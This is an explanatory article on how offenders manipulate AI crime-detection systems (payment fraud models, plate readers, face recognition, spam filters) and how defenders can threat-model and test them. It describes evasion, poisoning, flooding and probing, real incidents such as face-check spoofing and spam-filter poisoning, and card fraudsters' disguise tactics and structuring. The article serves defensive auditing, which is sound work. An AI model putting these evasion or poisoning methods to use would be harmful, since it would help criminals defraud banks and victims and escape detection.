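# Manipulated data and AI-based crime detection: how offenders evade it and how to guard against them

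## What AI-based crime detection does and where its data come from

AI-based crime detection uses machine learning to search large amounts of data for signs of possible crime. A program compares past cases, identifies the features that went with crime, and scores new cases by how closely they resemble the old ones. Banks use it on payments, police forces on pictures of cars and faces, and online platforms on messages and accounts. The model is usually a classifier, which sorts cases into categories such as suspicious and ordinary. A complete detection system includes data collection, the model's scoring, the resulting alerts, and human decisions.

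The people a crime detection system looks for have good reason to interfere with it, and they are the source of much of its data. An adversary is anyone who deliberately alters data to change what the system reports. Offenders are the obvious example, but an insider, a hostile state or a protester can also be an adversary.

### The systems in use

Payment monitoring is the most familiar kind of AI-based crime detection. When someone pays by card online, a model compares the payment with the cardholder's habits (location, browser, language setting, spending) and with the marks of known frauds. Hutchings, Pastrana and Clayton, in *Displacing big data*, a study of cybercrime from the late 2010s, note that the shop, the bank, the payment processor and an outside vendor may each run a separate system. The shop sees fraud against itself in detail, while the bank or vendor sees attempts across many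 targets. Banks also monitor accounts for money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds, and have begun to use AI to investigate suspicious activity as well as score it. According to McKinsey figures reported in The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, some banks cut human processing time by more than 40% once AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps) gathered the evidence and drafted the report, while people still made the decision. McKinsey is a consultancy that sells advice to banks, so the figure needs some caution. Gilfix and Gicqueau (2026), in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk*, report that HSBC and Google Cloud announced a project of this sort in June 2026.

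Police use number-plate recognition in two ways. The older is to match plates against a list of vehicles of interest and alert officers when one appears. In the United Kingdom, 12,076 camera sets and 1,878 mobile cameras send over 100 million plate readings a day to national systems, which keep them for a year, according to the police service's own data protection assessment, *National ANPR Service* (2025). The newer use is to search for patterns of movement, which needs no list. British police have tried out an app that applies machine learning to plate readings and picks out "suspicious" journeys, with drug-running gangs as the first target. *Police given AI tech to track ‘suspicious’ car journeys*, by Wilding and Hymas, reports its use in three of the nine regional organised crime units; the police describe it as a small proof of concept, separate from the national service. In the United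 States, the vendor Flock Safety has built a tool that can search by pattern of movement alone and link plate scans with case files, arrest records and emergency-call logs, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, which draws on reporting by WIRED.

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist. Wilding and Boffey's *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* reports, based on internal documents, that police in England and Wales scanned nearly 5 million faces in a year, twice as many as the year before. The government has since announced 40 more camera vans, according to *Police.AI*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI.

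Software that forecasts crime locations uses records of past offences. *Policing Predictive Policing* (Ferguson, 2017) describes the early American version, which took in the types and places of past crimes and returned a daily list of city blocks to patrol. British forces now use predictive models more widely, and RUSI lists forecasting demand and managing domestic abuse risk among the uses.

Both platforms and investigators monitor social media and the web. Platforms and email providers check their own traffic for hijacked accounts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords), partly by looking for sudden departures from an account owner's usual behaviour. Inabnett's *How AI is reshaping criminal justice* describes how investigators use AI to search social media posts, emails and phone records for evidence. Investigators also use open-source material, which is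 information anyone can lawfully obtain, such as posts, websites, public registers and the positions that ships broadcast.

The newest AI tools for crime detection are language models, which read and sort case material that used to take detectives weeks to go through. Police in Cape May County, New Jersey, used AI to look for missed clues in the decades-old disappearance of an eleven-year-old boy, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026).

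Police increasingly use these kinds together. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) reports that hundreds of American police departments have a real-time crime centre, which combines plate readers, body cameras, gunshot detectors, emergency calls and the cameras of private businesses that opt in on one screen. Each added feed brings in data from someone the police do not supervise.

Companies own many of the systems, so the police learn of their findings late. A shop that cancels a doubtful payment may never tell the police. In most countries banks must report suspected laundering to a national authority, which passes some of the reports to investigators. The police receive a conclusion, often without the data or the model behind it; Hutchings and colleagues note that vendors treat the workings of their systems as trade secrets. Even the number of cameras in a system can be hard to establish.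 Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026) compares four counts of Flock's cameras: the company claims over 120,000, volunteer mappers have found about 110,000, a private researcher has found as many as 175,000, and police agencies' public pages account for 39,465. Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over* cites security researchers who put the total above 335,000. Without a reliable count, an oversight body will struggle to determine who could tamper with the cameras.

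### One payment, from collection to label

Suppose someone uses a stolen card number to buy a laptop from an online shop. The shop collects the amount, the delivery address, the network address of the buyer's computer and some details of the browser. The buyer supplies nearly all of this, so collection is the first point at which an outsider can change the data. It is also the easiest, because it doesn't require breaking into a system.

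The shop or its vendor had earlier trained the model on past payments, each with a label recording whether it was a crime. From these, the model learned to recognize fraud. Some systems use no labels and model only normal activity, so that anything unusual stands out. An outsider can slowly add data to either kind of training set by making payments, because today's payments become part of next year's training data.

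The model now gives the laptop purchase a risk score. If the score passes a threshold, the purchase triggers an alert. People choose that threshold, and a lower one catches more fraud but also disturbs more honest customers. The buyer cannot change the score directly, but he can learn something about where the threshold lies by seeing whether the order goes through.

An employee then reviews the order and may contact the cardholder or the bank that issued the card. The bank can be slow to answer. Hutchings and colleagues explain that the merchant generally bears the loss for online purchases, so the bank has little incentive to hurry. The reviewer may then cancel the order or ask for another means of payment. An outsider can also interfere at this stage by posing as the cardholder or by giving reviewers more to check than they can manage.

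Weeks later, the real cardholder may dispute the charge. If so, the payment returns to the training data labelled "fraud". If nobody disputes it, it goes in as an ordinary payment, so a fraud that nobody notices becomes one more example of honest behaviour for the next version of the model.

In number-plate recognition, a camera reads the plate, software checks it against lists, and a match sends out an alert so that a patrol can stop the car. The British lists come from the vehicle licensing agency, the motor insurers' bureau, the police national computer and individual users, and the rules in *National ANPR Service* require a review of each list at least every 28 days. A driver can manipulate the data by altering the plate, and an insider can do so by altering a list. People who aren't hiding a crime can also interfere with the data. *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance* (De Dora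 and Villegas Bravo, 2026) describes a Florida man who protested by sitting beside a Flock camera with a homemade sign to block its view. Officers who use Flock's search tool can rate the results for relevance, and the ratings refine later results, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*. These ratings record officers' opinions, so they are weaker evidence than a cardholder's complaint or a court's verdict.

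### Evasion, poisoning, flooding and probing

Evasion means changing one's own data or behaviour, but not the model, so that a trained model scores it as ordinary. A thief does this when he keeps his purchases on a stolen card close in size to the cardholder's usual ones.

Poisoning means corrupting the data or labels from which a model learns. Spam filters learn partly from users' votes on what is spam, and spammers have cast false votes about their own emails. Hutchings and colleagues describe how providers responded with a second model that detects false votes and removes them before the main filter trains. RUSI also uses "poisoning" for the harm that incomplete or careless police records do to a model. That harm is unintentional, though the resulting errors may look much the same from outside.

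Flooding means sending so much false material that true signals are lost or reviewers are overwhelmed. If someone submits ten thousand invented reports to a police tip line overnight, reviewers spend a few minutes on each one and take longer to find the genuine reports among them.

Probing means submitting test cases to learn what a system flags. The standard example is a small purchase on a stolen card, made only to see whether it goes through. Probing does little damage by itself, and offenders usually do it to prepare for evasion.

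Much of the technical literature sorts attacks by whether they reach the training data ("causative") or only the finished model ("exploratory"). Poisoning is causative, while evasion and probing are exploratory. Researchers have defeated spam filters and malware classifiers with very few changes once they knew how the systems worked. Hutchings and colleagues caution that real offenders may struggle to learn enough about a system, or to run enough tests against it, to do the same. This caution applies to most laboratory results in this field. Laboratory attacks show what an informed adversary could achieve, but not how many adversaries are that well informed, which is harder to measure.

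### Why crime is unlike the weather

Fraud models, like weather models, extrapolate from records of the past. But "thunderclouds do not cheat", as Hutchings and colleagues put it, whereas people who work out how a system finds them can change what they do. Criminologists call this displacement, a change in the place, time, target or method of crime in response to prevention. For instance, when card checks on airline tickets improved, fraudsters moved to stealing loyalty points and travel agents' passwords.

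Displacement undermines the usual way of testing a model, which is to hold back some past cases and see how many it detects. This kind of test suits weather forecasting because last year's storms are a fair guide to next year's. Last year's fraud cases, however, show how offenders behaved before the model was in use, so a good score on them may be a poor guide to how well it works afterwards.

The police response to a forecast also changes the records. Ferguson describes patrols making arrests where the software sent them, and those arrests then being used in later forecasts.

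Prediction can still work. An offender has to get the goods delivered or the money moved, which limits how ordinary he can look. A bank also knows far more than any thief about how its customers normally behave. Hutchings and colleagues consider this the defender's real advantage, but hold that the defender must keep adapting just to remain as effective as before. That requires a steady supply of correctly labelled new crimes, which successful evasion cuts off.

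### Recall, precision and a million payments

Recall is the share of true cases that a system flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true. When crime is rare, a system can have high recall but very low precision, and a worked example with invented round numbers shows why.

A bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are illicit. Its detection system has a recall of 90%, so it flags 900 of the illicit payments and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 ordinary payments, which adds 9,990 false alerts. Reviewers must check 10,890 alerts, of which only about 8% are correct (900/10,890), a share known as the system's precision.

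The false alerts in this example occur because ordinary payments outnumber illicit ones by 999 to 1, not because the model is faulty. To make half of the alerts true at the same recall, the bank would have to cut the share of ordinary payments it flags from 1% to about 0.09%. Tom's Hardware reports a similar warning, based on the same arithmetic, from Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, who says that software for spotting suspicious driving will flag far more innocent people than wrongdoers. Whether he is right about a particular system depends on its error rate and on how rare the crime is, but for most serious crimes he is probably right.

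Now suppose that offenders learn to evade the system and recall falls to 60%.

| | Before evasion | After evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit payments flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Illicit payments missed | 100 | 400 |
| Ordinary payments flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| All alerts | 10,890 | 10,590 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Share of all payments sorted correctly | 98.99% | 98.96% |

Missed crimes have quadrupled, yet the number of alerts has dropped by less than 3%, a change that a quiet week could produce. The share of payments sorted correctly, which vendors often quote as "accuracy", has barely moved. (A system that flagged nothing at all would score 99.9% on that measure.)

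Precision falls, and a bank that records the outcome of every review might notice, but it could misread the cause. If offenders had instead made a third fewer illicit payments while recall stayed at 90%, reviewers would see almost the same queue, with about 600 true alerts among some 10,600. The bank cannot distinguish successful evasion from a drop in crime using the alerts alone. With card fraud, cardholders' complaints eventually show which has happened. Money laundering seldom has a victim who checks a statement and complains, so the 400 missed payments may never be discovered.

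## Listing who can alter each input, and how

A bank cannot tell from alerts alone whether offenders are evading its system, so it has to start by examining the incoming data and the people who supply them. Security engineers call the result a threat model, which lists who could interfere with a system, how, and why. A threat model for a detection system is more useful if it covers each input separately, because the same person may control one input completely but be unable to alter another.

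### Five questions about each input

The analyst first lists every input that can change what the system reports. Besides the data that the model scores, these include labels on past cases, watchlists, officers' ratings of search results, the alert threshold and a vendor's software updates. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that a threat model should describe the whole system, because adversaries never face the model alone. One of their cases is Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The upper layers block bulk attempts, partly with ordinary rules, and few messages reach the deep learning at the bottom. An analyst who listed only the inputs to that last layer would miss most of the defence and most of the ways round it.

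For each input, the analyst then answers five questions:

1. Who can write to it, directly or by getting someone else to?
2. What would they gain from a change?
3. What would they have to know to make a change that works?
4. What would it cost them in money, time and risk of arrest?
5. Would they see the result, and how soon?

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) separates people inside the organisation (its employees and clients) from everyone else, which is a useful rough way to start listing who can alter an input. The list should include everyone who has access, whether or not they are suspected of anything. Britain's number-plate watchlists have four kinds of supplier, so the "watchlist" row needs four entries, each covering that supplier's own staff.

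"The model is secret" is not a sufficient answer to the third question. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, an early and much-used framework, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) advise assuming that the adversary knows which learning algorithm the defender uses. They also doubt that keeping the training data secret helps much, since anyone who knows the subject can guess a good deal of what is in it. Hiding which features the model uses is more realistic, at least where only a few organisations run the system. A vendor that sells one model to many customers learns about new tricks sooner, but an adversary who gets a copy can then test against it in private.

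Published research is of little help in filling in the cost column. Researchers usually measure cost in queries, meaning test inputs sent to the model. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing alone. An offender in a hurry would prefer the third-placed team's method. Apruzzese and colleagues also found 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three of these gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort. The analyst will have to estimate this column, preferably with an investigator who knows what offenders pay for things.

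The fifth question matters because an adversary who sees results can learn from them. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a system that answers "Request denied", which lets an adversary map out what it accepts by sending many requests. A few well-chosen requests may be enough if he knows the algorithm, but if he knows nothing about the kind of boundary the model draws between suspicious and ordinary, the number he needs may grow with the number of possible inputs.

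### Three systems compared

The table answers the questions for two inputs to each of three systems. The entries are judgements about a typical system, and an analyst would replace them with facts about a specific system.

| System and input | Who can alter it | Gain | Must know | Cost | Sees the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment monitoring: payment details | Anyone holding a card number | The payment goes through | The cardholder's usual habits | Low; perhaps the loss of the card | Yes, often at once |
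| Payment monitoring: labels on past payments | Cardholders, reviewers | The model learns fraud as ordinary | How the bank assigns labels | Low for a customer; a job for an employee | Rarely |
| Plate readers: the plate itself | The driver | A journey goes unrecorded, or goes down to someone else | Very little | Low, but an officer may notice | Only if a patrol stops the car |
| Plate readers: the watchlist | Staff at each supplying body | A wanted car raises no alert | How others check the list | High: dismissal and prosecution | Yes, by looking up the entry |
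| Web monitoring: posts and pages | Anyone | Investigators miss a real threat or chase a false one | Which words or accounts the tool follows | Almost nothing | Seldom |
| Web monitoring: reports from the public | Anyone | Attention shifts to a rival or an innocent person | How to file a report | Almost nothing | Sometimes, if a platform closes an account |

A buyer quickly finds out whether an order has gone through and can try a different one, but a driver who has altered a plate usually cannot tell whether a camera misread it. Apruzzese and colleagues call systems like the plate camera "invisible" to the people they watch, who may not even know that machine learning is involved. Such systems are harder to probe, though offenders can still get feedback from an insider or from evidence that prosecutors disclose at trial.

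The watchlist row differs from the others. The watchlist is hard to exploit and few people can do it, but those people have advantages that outsiders lack, including a way to check that the change worked. A threat model that considers only outsiders would leave this row blank.

### From the questions to the standard taxonomy

Researchers and auditors have names for the different kinds of attack, and an analyst needs them to find the right tests. Barreno and colleagues classified attacks along three axes, using software that monitors network traffic for break-ins as their example. The first axis is influence, which separates causative from exploratory attacks. The second is the kind of harm, which is either an integrity attack that gets malicious traffic classified as normal or an availability attack that causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes useless. The third is specificity,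 which ranges from targeted attacks, where the adversary cares about one case or a few, to indiscriminate ones, where any missed case will do.

Specificity, meaning whether an offender needs a particular input to pass or just any of many, deserves more attention than it usually gets in crime detection. A launderer with one large transfer needs that transfer to pass, whereas a gang with ten thousand stolen card numbers needs only some of them to work, no matter which, so it can look for the model's weakest spot. Average recall is therefore a poor predictor of the gang's success.

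*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added a third kind of harm, privacy, in which the adversary uses the system's responses to extract confidential information. It also described the contest as a game in which the defender chooses a learning algorithm, *H*, and the adversary chooses two procedures, the first for altering the training data and the second for altering the data that the system will later see. The algorithm turns the altered training data into a classifier, *f*, and the evaluator compares *f*(*x*) with the true answer *y* for each later case *x*. In an exploratory attack, the adversary does not use the first procedure. A threat model written this way can serve as a test plan because it specifies which data the tester may alter and at which step.

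Two attacks that Huang and colleagues ran on a spam filter show how the axes combine. In the first, they sent emails containing a huge vocabulary of ordinary words. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail in general. In the second, they guessed at the words in one message and got the filter to block it. Both attacks are causative and aim at availability, but the first is indiscriminate and the second targeted. The attacker hopes the victim will get fed up and switch the filter off, a motive that a list of "ways to avoid detection" would miss because neither attack hides any spam directly.

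*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the fullest current classification of attacks, grouping them by stage, goal, capability and knowledge.

| | Barreno and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Causative or exploratory | The same | Training or deployment |
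| Goal | Integrity or availability | Adds privacy | Availability, integrity or privacy |
| Breadth | Targeted to indiscriminate | The same | Mainly a way of dividing poisoning attacks |
| Knowledge | Discussed, but not an axis | Discussed, but not an axis | White-box, gray-box or black-box |
| Access | Implied by "when" | Implied by "when" | Six listed capabilities |

The six capabilities are control of the training data, the model, the data it later scores, and its source code; some limit on control over labels; and the ability to send queries. They correspond closely to the question "who can write to it?". A white-box adversary knows the training data and the model's design and settings. A black-box adversary knows little or none of this and may only be able to send queries. A gray-box adversary falls anywhere in between, and may know, for example, which features a bank uses but not the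 model's parameters.

Auditors can misread some of these terms because papers use them differently. For Barreno and colleagues, "targeted" means aimed at particular cases. In the literature on evasion that Vassilev and colleagues review, it can also mean that the adversary chooses which wrong answer the model gives. This second meaning doesn't apply when the only answers are "suspicious" and "ordinary", because there is only one wrong answer to choose. The meaning of "black-box" varies even more. Apruzzese and colleagues quote one paper in which a black-box adversary has no comparable data, and another in which he already has models trained for the same task. An auditor who reads that a system "withstood black-box attacks" should ask what data and models the testers had.

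Evasion and poisoning fit the scheme easily, and probing falls under query access. Flooding fits badly because the taxonomies treat availability as a property of the model or its service, whereas a flood of false tips can exhaust the people who read the output even when the model and service work perfectly. The analyst therefore has to add reviewers' time to the list of things an adversary can use up.

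### Crimes and exercises in the incident record

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of the ways adversaries attack AI systems, with case studies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 20 new case studies, a switch to monthly releases and a filter that separates mature techniques from emerging ones. Several large banks took part in the work. The cases include both incidents and exercises, and PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries, labels each case as one or the other. Anyone who cites ATLAS as proof of a threat should check that label first.

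In the costliest crime described here, two people got past the face recognition guarding a Chinese local government's tax system by feeding it false camera images, according to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities. They set up a shell company, sent invoices through the system to supposed clients, and collected $77 million from the scheme, which began in 2018. MITRE cites the case in its ATLAS fact sheet to show how much such attacks can cost.

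Vassilev and colleagues describe similar crimes in the United States. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that state agencies used for unemployment benefits, not counting any it missed. People wore masks, used deepfakes (images or video faked with AI), or held up pictures of someone else. Federal prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs and fake driving licences in a $2.5 million fraud.

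Criminals have tried poisoning too. In several large campaigns around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. In another ATLAS case, someone submitted many near-copies of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a shared service for analysing suspicious files, and caused the service to misclassify that ransomware family. Vassilev and colleagues point out that both systems kept learning from new submissions after release.

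In exercises, security researchers have evaded a commercial malware detector, a detector for the traffic by which malware receives its orders, and an email protection system. To evade the email system, they trained a copy of its model and used what they learned from the copy against the original. Vassilev and colleagues state that these demonstrations did not lead to real-world attacks. MITRE's own testers fooled a commercial face identification service, a case that PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* lists as an exercise. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, describes another exercise, in which testers from the biometrics company iProov used publicly available face-swapping software to pass a remote identity check in a test environment. iProov sells protection against this kind of fraud, so independent confirmation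 would be useful, though the ID.me cases make the result easy to believe.

According to the published accounts, none of the crimes described here required knowledge of a model's inner workings. None involved a police system either. The tax and benefits cases concern identity checks, where the adversary has to pass as a particular person and learns at once whether he has succeeded. When a street camera compares passers-by with a watchlist, however, a wanted man only has to look unlike himself, and he doesn't learn whether he has evaded it. The spam and malware cases are closer to crime detection, and their lessons apply best to systems that retrain on whatever the public sends them.

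### How much laboratory attacks should count

Many of the strongest laboratory attacks use gradients, which show how the model's score would move if each part of the input changed slightly. An adversary who can compute them knows which small changes to make. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real adversaries don't use gradients. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case that involved them. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which had marked thousands of pages in one month as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. (The number is about 9,000 in their slides, but 4,600 in Vassilev and colleagues' description of the same study.) The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues report that the rest included 100 pages that someone had altered to mislead the detector, using decades-old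 tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

The finding is good evidence that simple tricks work and that criminals use them. It is weaker evidence that they use nothing more sophisticated, because analysts only looked at pages the model was uncertain about. An optimised attack that made the smallest possible change would leave a page near the model's boundary, where analysts would probably have seen it. But if an attack went well past the boundary, the model would confidently score the page as "ordinary" and no analyst would have looked at it. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that some attackers may compute gradients, though nobody can yet prove it.

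Work on network intrusion detection goes further. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) concludes that such attacks are impractical, especially against models that change over time. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot access the model's gradients or send it queries and read the answers, and that the features of network traffic depend on one another so closely that most calculated changes would be impossible to carry out. On this view, defences against gradient attacks are not worthwhile because they take a lot of resources and prevent little. An organisation can manage the risk with other layers of security and leave the model as it is. Practitioners seem to have reached the same conclusion on their own. In an earlier survey by Grosse, one answered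 "Why do so?" when asked about securing their models.

How far this carries over depends on the inputs listed in the table. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, since outsiders have already reverse engineered Flock's search tool for police, as TechRadar reported. The second fails for payment systems, which give outsiders at least a yes or no. The third holds up better, because a thief still needs the laptop delivered somewhere. Regular retraining makes an adversary's knowledge of the old model out of date, but it also gives him a chance to influence the new one, as the Gmail and VirusTotal cases show.

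Grosse and colleagues anonymously surveyed 271 people who build AI systems about what outsiders can access, and 201 answered every question. Each of the six most-studied types of attack, including evasion and poisoning, was possible against some systems in use. But researchers tended to assume that attackers could see more of the training data and make more queries than companies allow. Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through social media, online groups and personal contacts, so the survey cannot give reliable rates for industry as a whole. It also covered AI of every kind, and most companies don't get their data from the people they are trying to catch.

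"Share of the training data" can also mislead when crime is rare. In the earlier example, 1,000 of a bank's million payments were illicit, so offenders supplied only 0.1% of the data, well below what researchers assume in many laboratory attacks. If nobody disputed the 400 illicit payments that the bank missed after evasion, they would enter the training data labelled as ordinary. Those 400 are 0.04% of all payments but 40% of the illicit ones. An auditor should ask for both percentages, though the second will usually have to be an estimate.

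Those who think laboratory attacks deserve more weight have three replies, some stronger than others. One is that incidents go unreported. This must be true to some extent, because vendors keep quiet about failures, ATLAS depends partly on what people submit, and the victim of a successful evasion may never know of it. Underreporting is a good reason to distrust a low count, but it doesn't show that the true count is high, since there could be any number of hidden attacks, including none.

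A better reply is that attacks get cheaper. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who observed that criminals' main expense is not computation but the engineering needed to build a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark. If he is right, optimised attacks are rare at present because skilled programming is expensive, and AI agents able to break published defences may lower that cost. The face-swapping case supports his point, since the testers built nothing difficult from scratch. A threat model that relies on attacks being expensive should therefore state when their cost was assessed.

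The last reply is that testers should imitate white-box adversaries even though they are rare. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason for such tests is to measure a system against the worst case. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a detector has a recall of 90% on untouched data and 40% when testers with full knowledge of it may alter a fixed set of details. If an offender knows less and can alter only the same details, recall should be somewhere between the two. The defender can therefore treat 40% as a floor without guessing how clever offenders are.

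However, the floor holds only for the changes that the testers allowed themselves, so a test restricted to tiny, invisible alterations of an image gives no assurance about cropping. The testers may also have missed the best attack, in which case the true worst case is lower than 40%. It could instead be higher if they made changes that no offender could make in practice, such as altering the bank's own record of a customer's past spending. Black-box methods bring laboratory tests closer to real conditions, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent ones typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. A thousand queries are easy to run against a copy of the model on one's own computer, but against a live payment system they could mean a thousand attempted purchases, which a bank has a fair chance of noticing.

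Apruzzese and colleagues are therefore right about where to start with most detection systems. The first tests should cover inputs that outsiders can easily alter, beginning with those where they can also see the result. People who know the crime should design these tests, using the crude methods that offenders already use. White-box tests should come next, for any system whose model an insider could copy or whose vendor sells it widely, and for any system where a single miss would be very serious. If the analyst decides not to test an input, they should record a reason in the threat model that someone can later check. For example, "no outsider has a copy of the model" is a better reason than "attack too sophisticated", because a reviewer can check whether the model has leaked.

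## Testing detection in payment data

Tests of a payment system can start with the tricks that offenders share with each other. Hutchings and colleagues collected examples, largely from criminal forums and markets for stolen data, and left some details vague to avoid helping offenders. Their case studies show which tricks offenders recommend, but not how often the tricks work. They may also lack the most reliable ways past a bank's checks, because offenders have good reason not to post those on a forum.

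### What offenders do

Guides on stolen-data markets advise card thieves to imitate the cardholder's language, time zone and approximate location, and not to shop while the cardholder would be asleep. In a 2016 experiment that Hutchings and colleagues describe, researchers leaked the passwords of Gmail accounts they controlled. Most visitors looked around, but some connected from near the owner's supposed home and others disguised their browser. So at least some people behave as the guides advise, though the experiment involved email, not cards. A matching time zone is therefore poor evidence that a buyer is honest, though a foreign one is still a useful warning sign because some thieves are careless.

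Others make the purchase look ordinary. An offender orders something unremarkable, waits for it to pass the shop's fraud check, and then contacts the shop, posing as the cardholder, to change the order to what he wants. The model may have scored the original order reasonably, but the shop sends something else. Tests that use only original orders would miss this, so the tester should check whether changing an order triggers a new score.

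The trade in fraudulently obtained airline tickets shows how these tricks develop. Fraudsters booked shortly before departure so that the plane would leave before anyone flagged the payment. They therefore bought each leg of a journey separately, and one-way tickets became a warning sign. Fraudsters then began booking return flights that nobody intended to take, which cost the traveller nothing because the payment was fraudulent. Late booking is harder to give up because an early booking leaves time for checks. But honest travellers also book late, and Hutchings and colleagues point out that a business may make more money by tolerating some fraud than by turning real customers away.

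Insiders can help an offender avoid the system or learn how it works. In one forum post, the writer noted that a credit reporting agency was moving offices and hiring data-entry staff. In another, the writer asked for anyone who had access to the software used by cheque-cashing shops, or who knew an employee with "morals which are questionable". These posts show that offenders look for insiders, though they don't show that offenders found any. They are still a reason to doubt a threat model that assumes outsiders don't know the system's rules.

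The simplest way to evade detection is to choose an unprotected target. Ticket fraudsters recommended small travel agencies that couldn't afford extra fraud detection, and some small family firms have closed because of fraud. Large merchants can have weak points too, such as call centres that don't use the fraud system or can give it much less data. A good test result for a merchant's website is therefore weak evidence that detection works for its telephone orders.

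Hutchings and colleagues still think the business has the advantage because it knows its customers better. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that supports this view, in which most fraudsters seem not to consider the cardholder's past behaviour before their first fraud with a newly stolen card. A thief can easily copy the cardholder's time zone, but he would need the card's payment history to know that its owner never spends more than £40 at a time.

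### When a disguise is worth the cost

An offender who is thinking about money will pay for a disguise only if it saves him more than it costs. Suppose the system catches him with probability *p*₀ if he changes nothing and *p*₁ if he makes a change. If being caught would cost him *L* and the change costs *C*, then his expected loss is *p*₀*L* without the change and *p*₁*L* + *C* with it. The change therefore pays if

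(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*.

If a change cuts the probability of detection from 0.5 to 0.2 and £2,000 is at stake, it is worth up to 0.3 × £2,000 = £600 to an offender. Resetting a computer's clock costs almost nothing, so he will do it even for a tiny benefit, but renting a delivery address near the cardholder's home for £700 would not be worthwhile. Other things being equal, a feature that costs more to fake is therefore safer to rely on.

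One-off costs need separate treatment because an offender can spread them over many payments. If the disguise depends on information from a bribed employee, and that information stays useful for 50 payments of this kind, a bribe of up to £30,000 is worthwhile for the offender. Most insiders would refuse even that, but a threat model that compared the bribe with a single payment would understate the risk.

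A tester can estimate *p*₀ and *p*₁ by changing one feature in past fraud cases and scoring them again. Investigators can help estimate *C* and *L*, though *L* is hard to estimate because it includes the risk of punishment as well as lost goods and cards. The estimates will be rough but good enough to show which features to test first. Giving the faked feature less weight may also make a cheap disguise less attractive, because changing that feature would then make less difference to the probability of detection.

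The formula leaves out the offender's other options. If a disguise is too expensive, he may go to a less protected shop instead of giving up. The formula also assumes that he knows the two probabilities, but in practice he acts on a guess. That is why banks keep their alert thresholds secret.

### Do money launderers know the thresholds?

Launderers face a similar choice over the size of their payments. A large payment is more likely to raise an alert, but splitting the money into many small ones, known as structuring or smurfing, takes time and people. American law requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, and in 1986 Congress outlawed structuring to avoid that public threshold. Banks also set their own confidential thresholds. A launderer who knows a bank's threshold can keep payments just below it instead of guessing low and making extra transactions. If a threshold has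 leaked, payments should cluster just below it.

In *Searching for Smurfs* (2023, published in the *Journal of Quantitative Criminology* in 2025), Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer looked for such a pile-up at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. They examined payments from 2019, about 50,000 of one type and 250,000 of another, and kept the types and thresholds confidential.

They borrowed their method from economists who study how people report incomes just below a tax threshold. They grouped the payments by size on a logarithmic scale and fitted a smooth curve to the groups, leaving out those around the threshold. The curve estimates how many payments of each size there would be if nobody were avoiding the threshold. They then calculated

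*ζ* = (actual − predicted payments just below the threshold) + (predicted − actual payments above it, up to a chosen limit),

with every quantity expressed as a share of all payments. Smurfing raises both terms because it removes larger payments and adds smaller ones. To allow for chance, they recalculated *ζ* on 10,000 random resamples of the data and treated it as evidence of smurfing only if about 95% of the results were above zero.

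Simulations tested how small an amount of smurfing the method could detect. When launderers split 0.5% of payments, every version of the test detected the smurfing in both datasets. At 0.1%, no version detected it in the smaller dataset, where launderers had split only 49 payments, but two of the three versions detected it in the larger one.

No version of the test found smurfing in the bank's real payments. The bank had also removed one of the thresholds in 2020 or 2021, which allowed a second check. If launderers had been keeping payments below that threshold, the pattern of payment sizes should have changed after its removal. Jensen and colleagues compared the last month the threshold was in force with the same period a year later and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.26).

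The result is reassuring, but the test is probably less sensitive on the real data than in the simulations. In the smaller dataset, *ζ* fell as low as −3.2%, compared with about −0.5% in the matching simulation without smurfing. Smurfing can't explain a negative value, so the curve probably fitted the real payments less well. In the simulation, splitting 0.5% of payments raised *ζ* by about 1.5 percentage points, and an error of 3 points could hide that rise. The before-and-after comparison is even less sensitive. At 50,000 payments a year, each month has only about 4,000, and with samples that small the test would usually miss a change affecting less than about 3% of payments.

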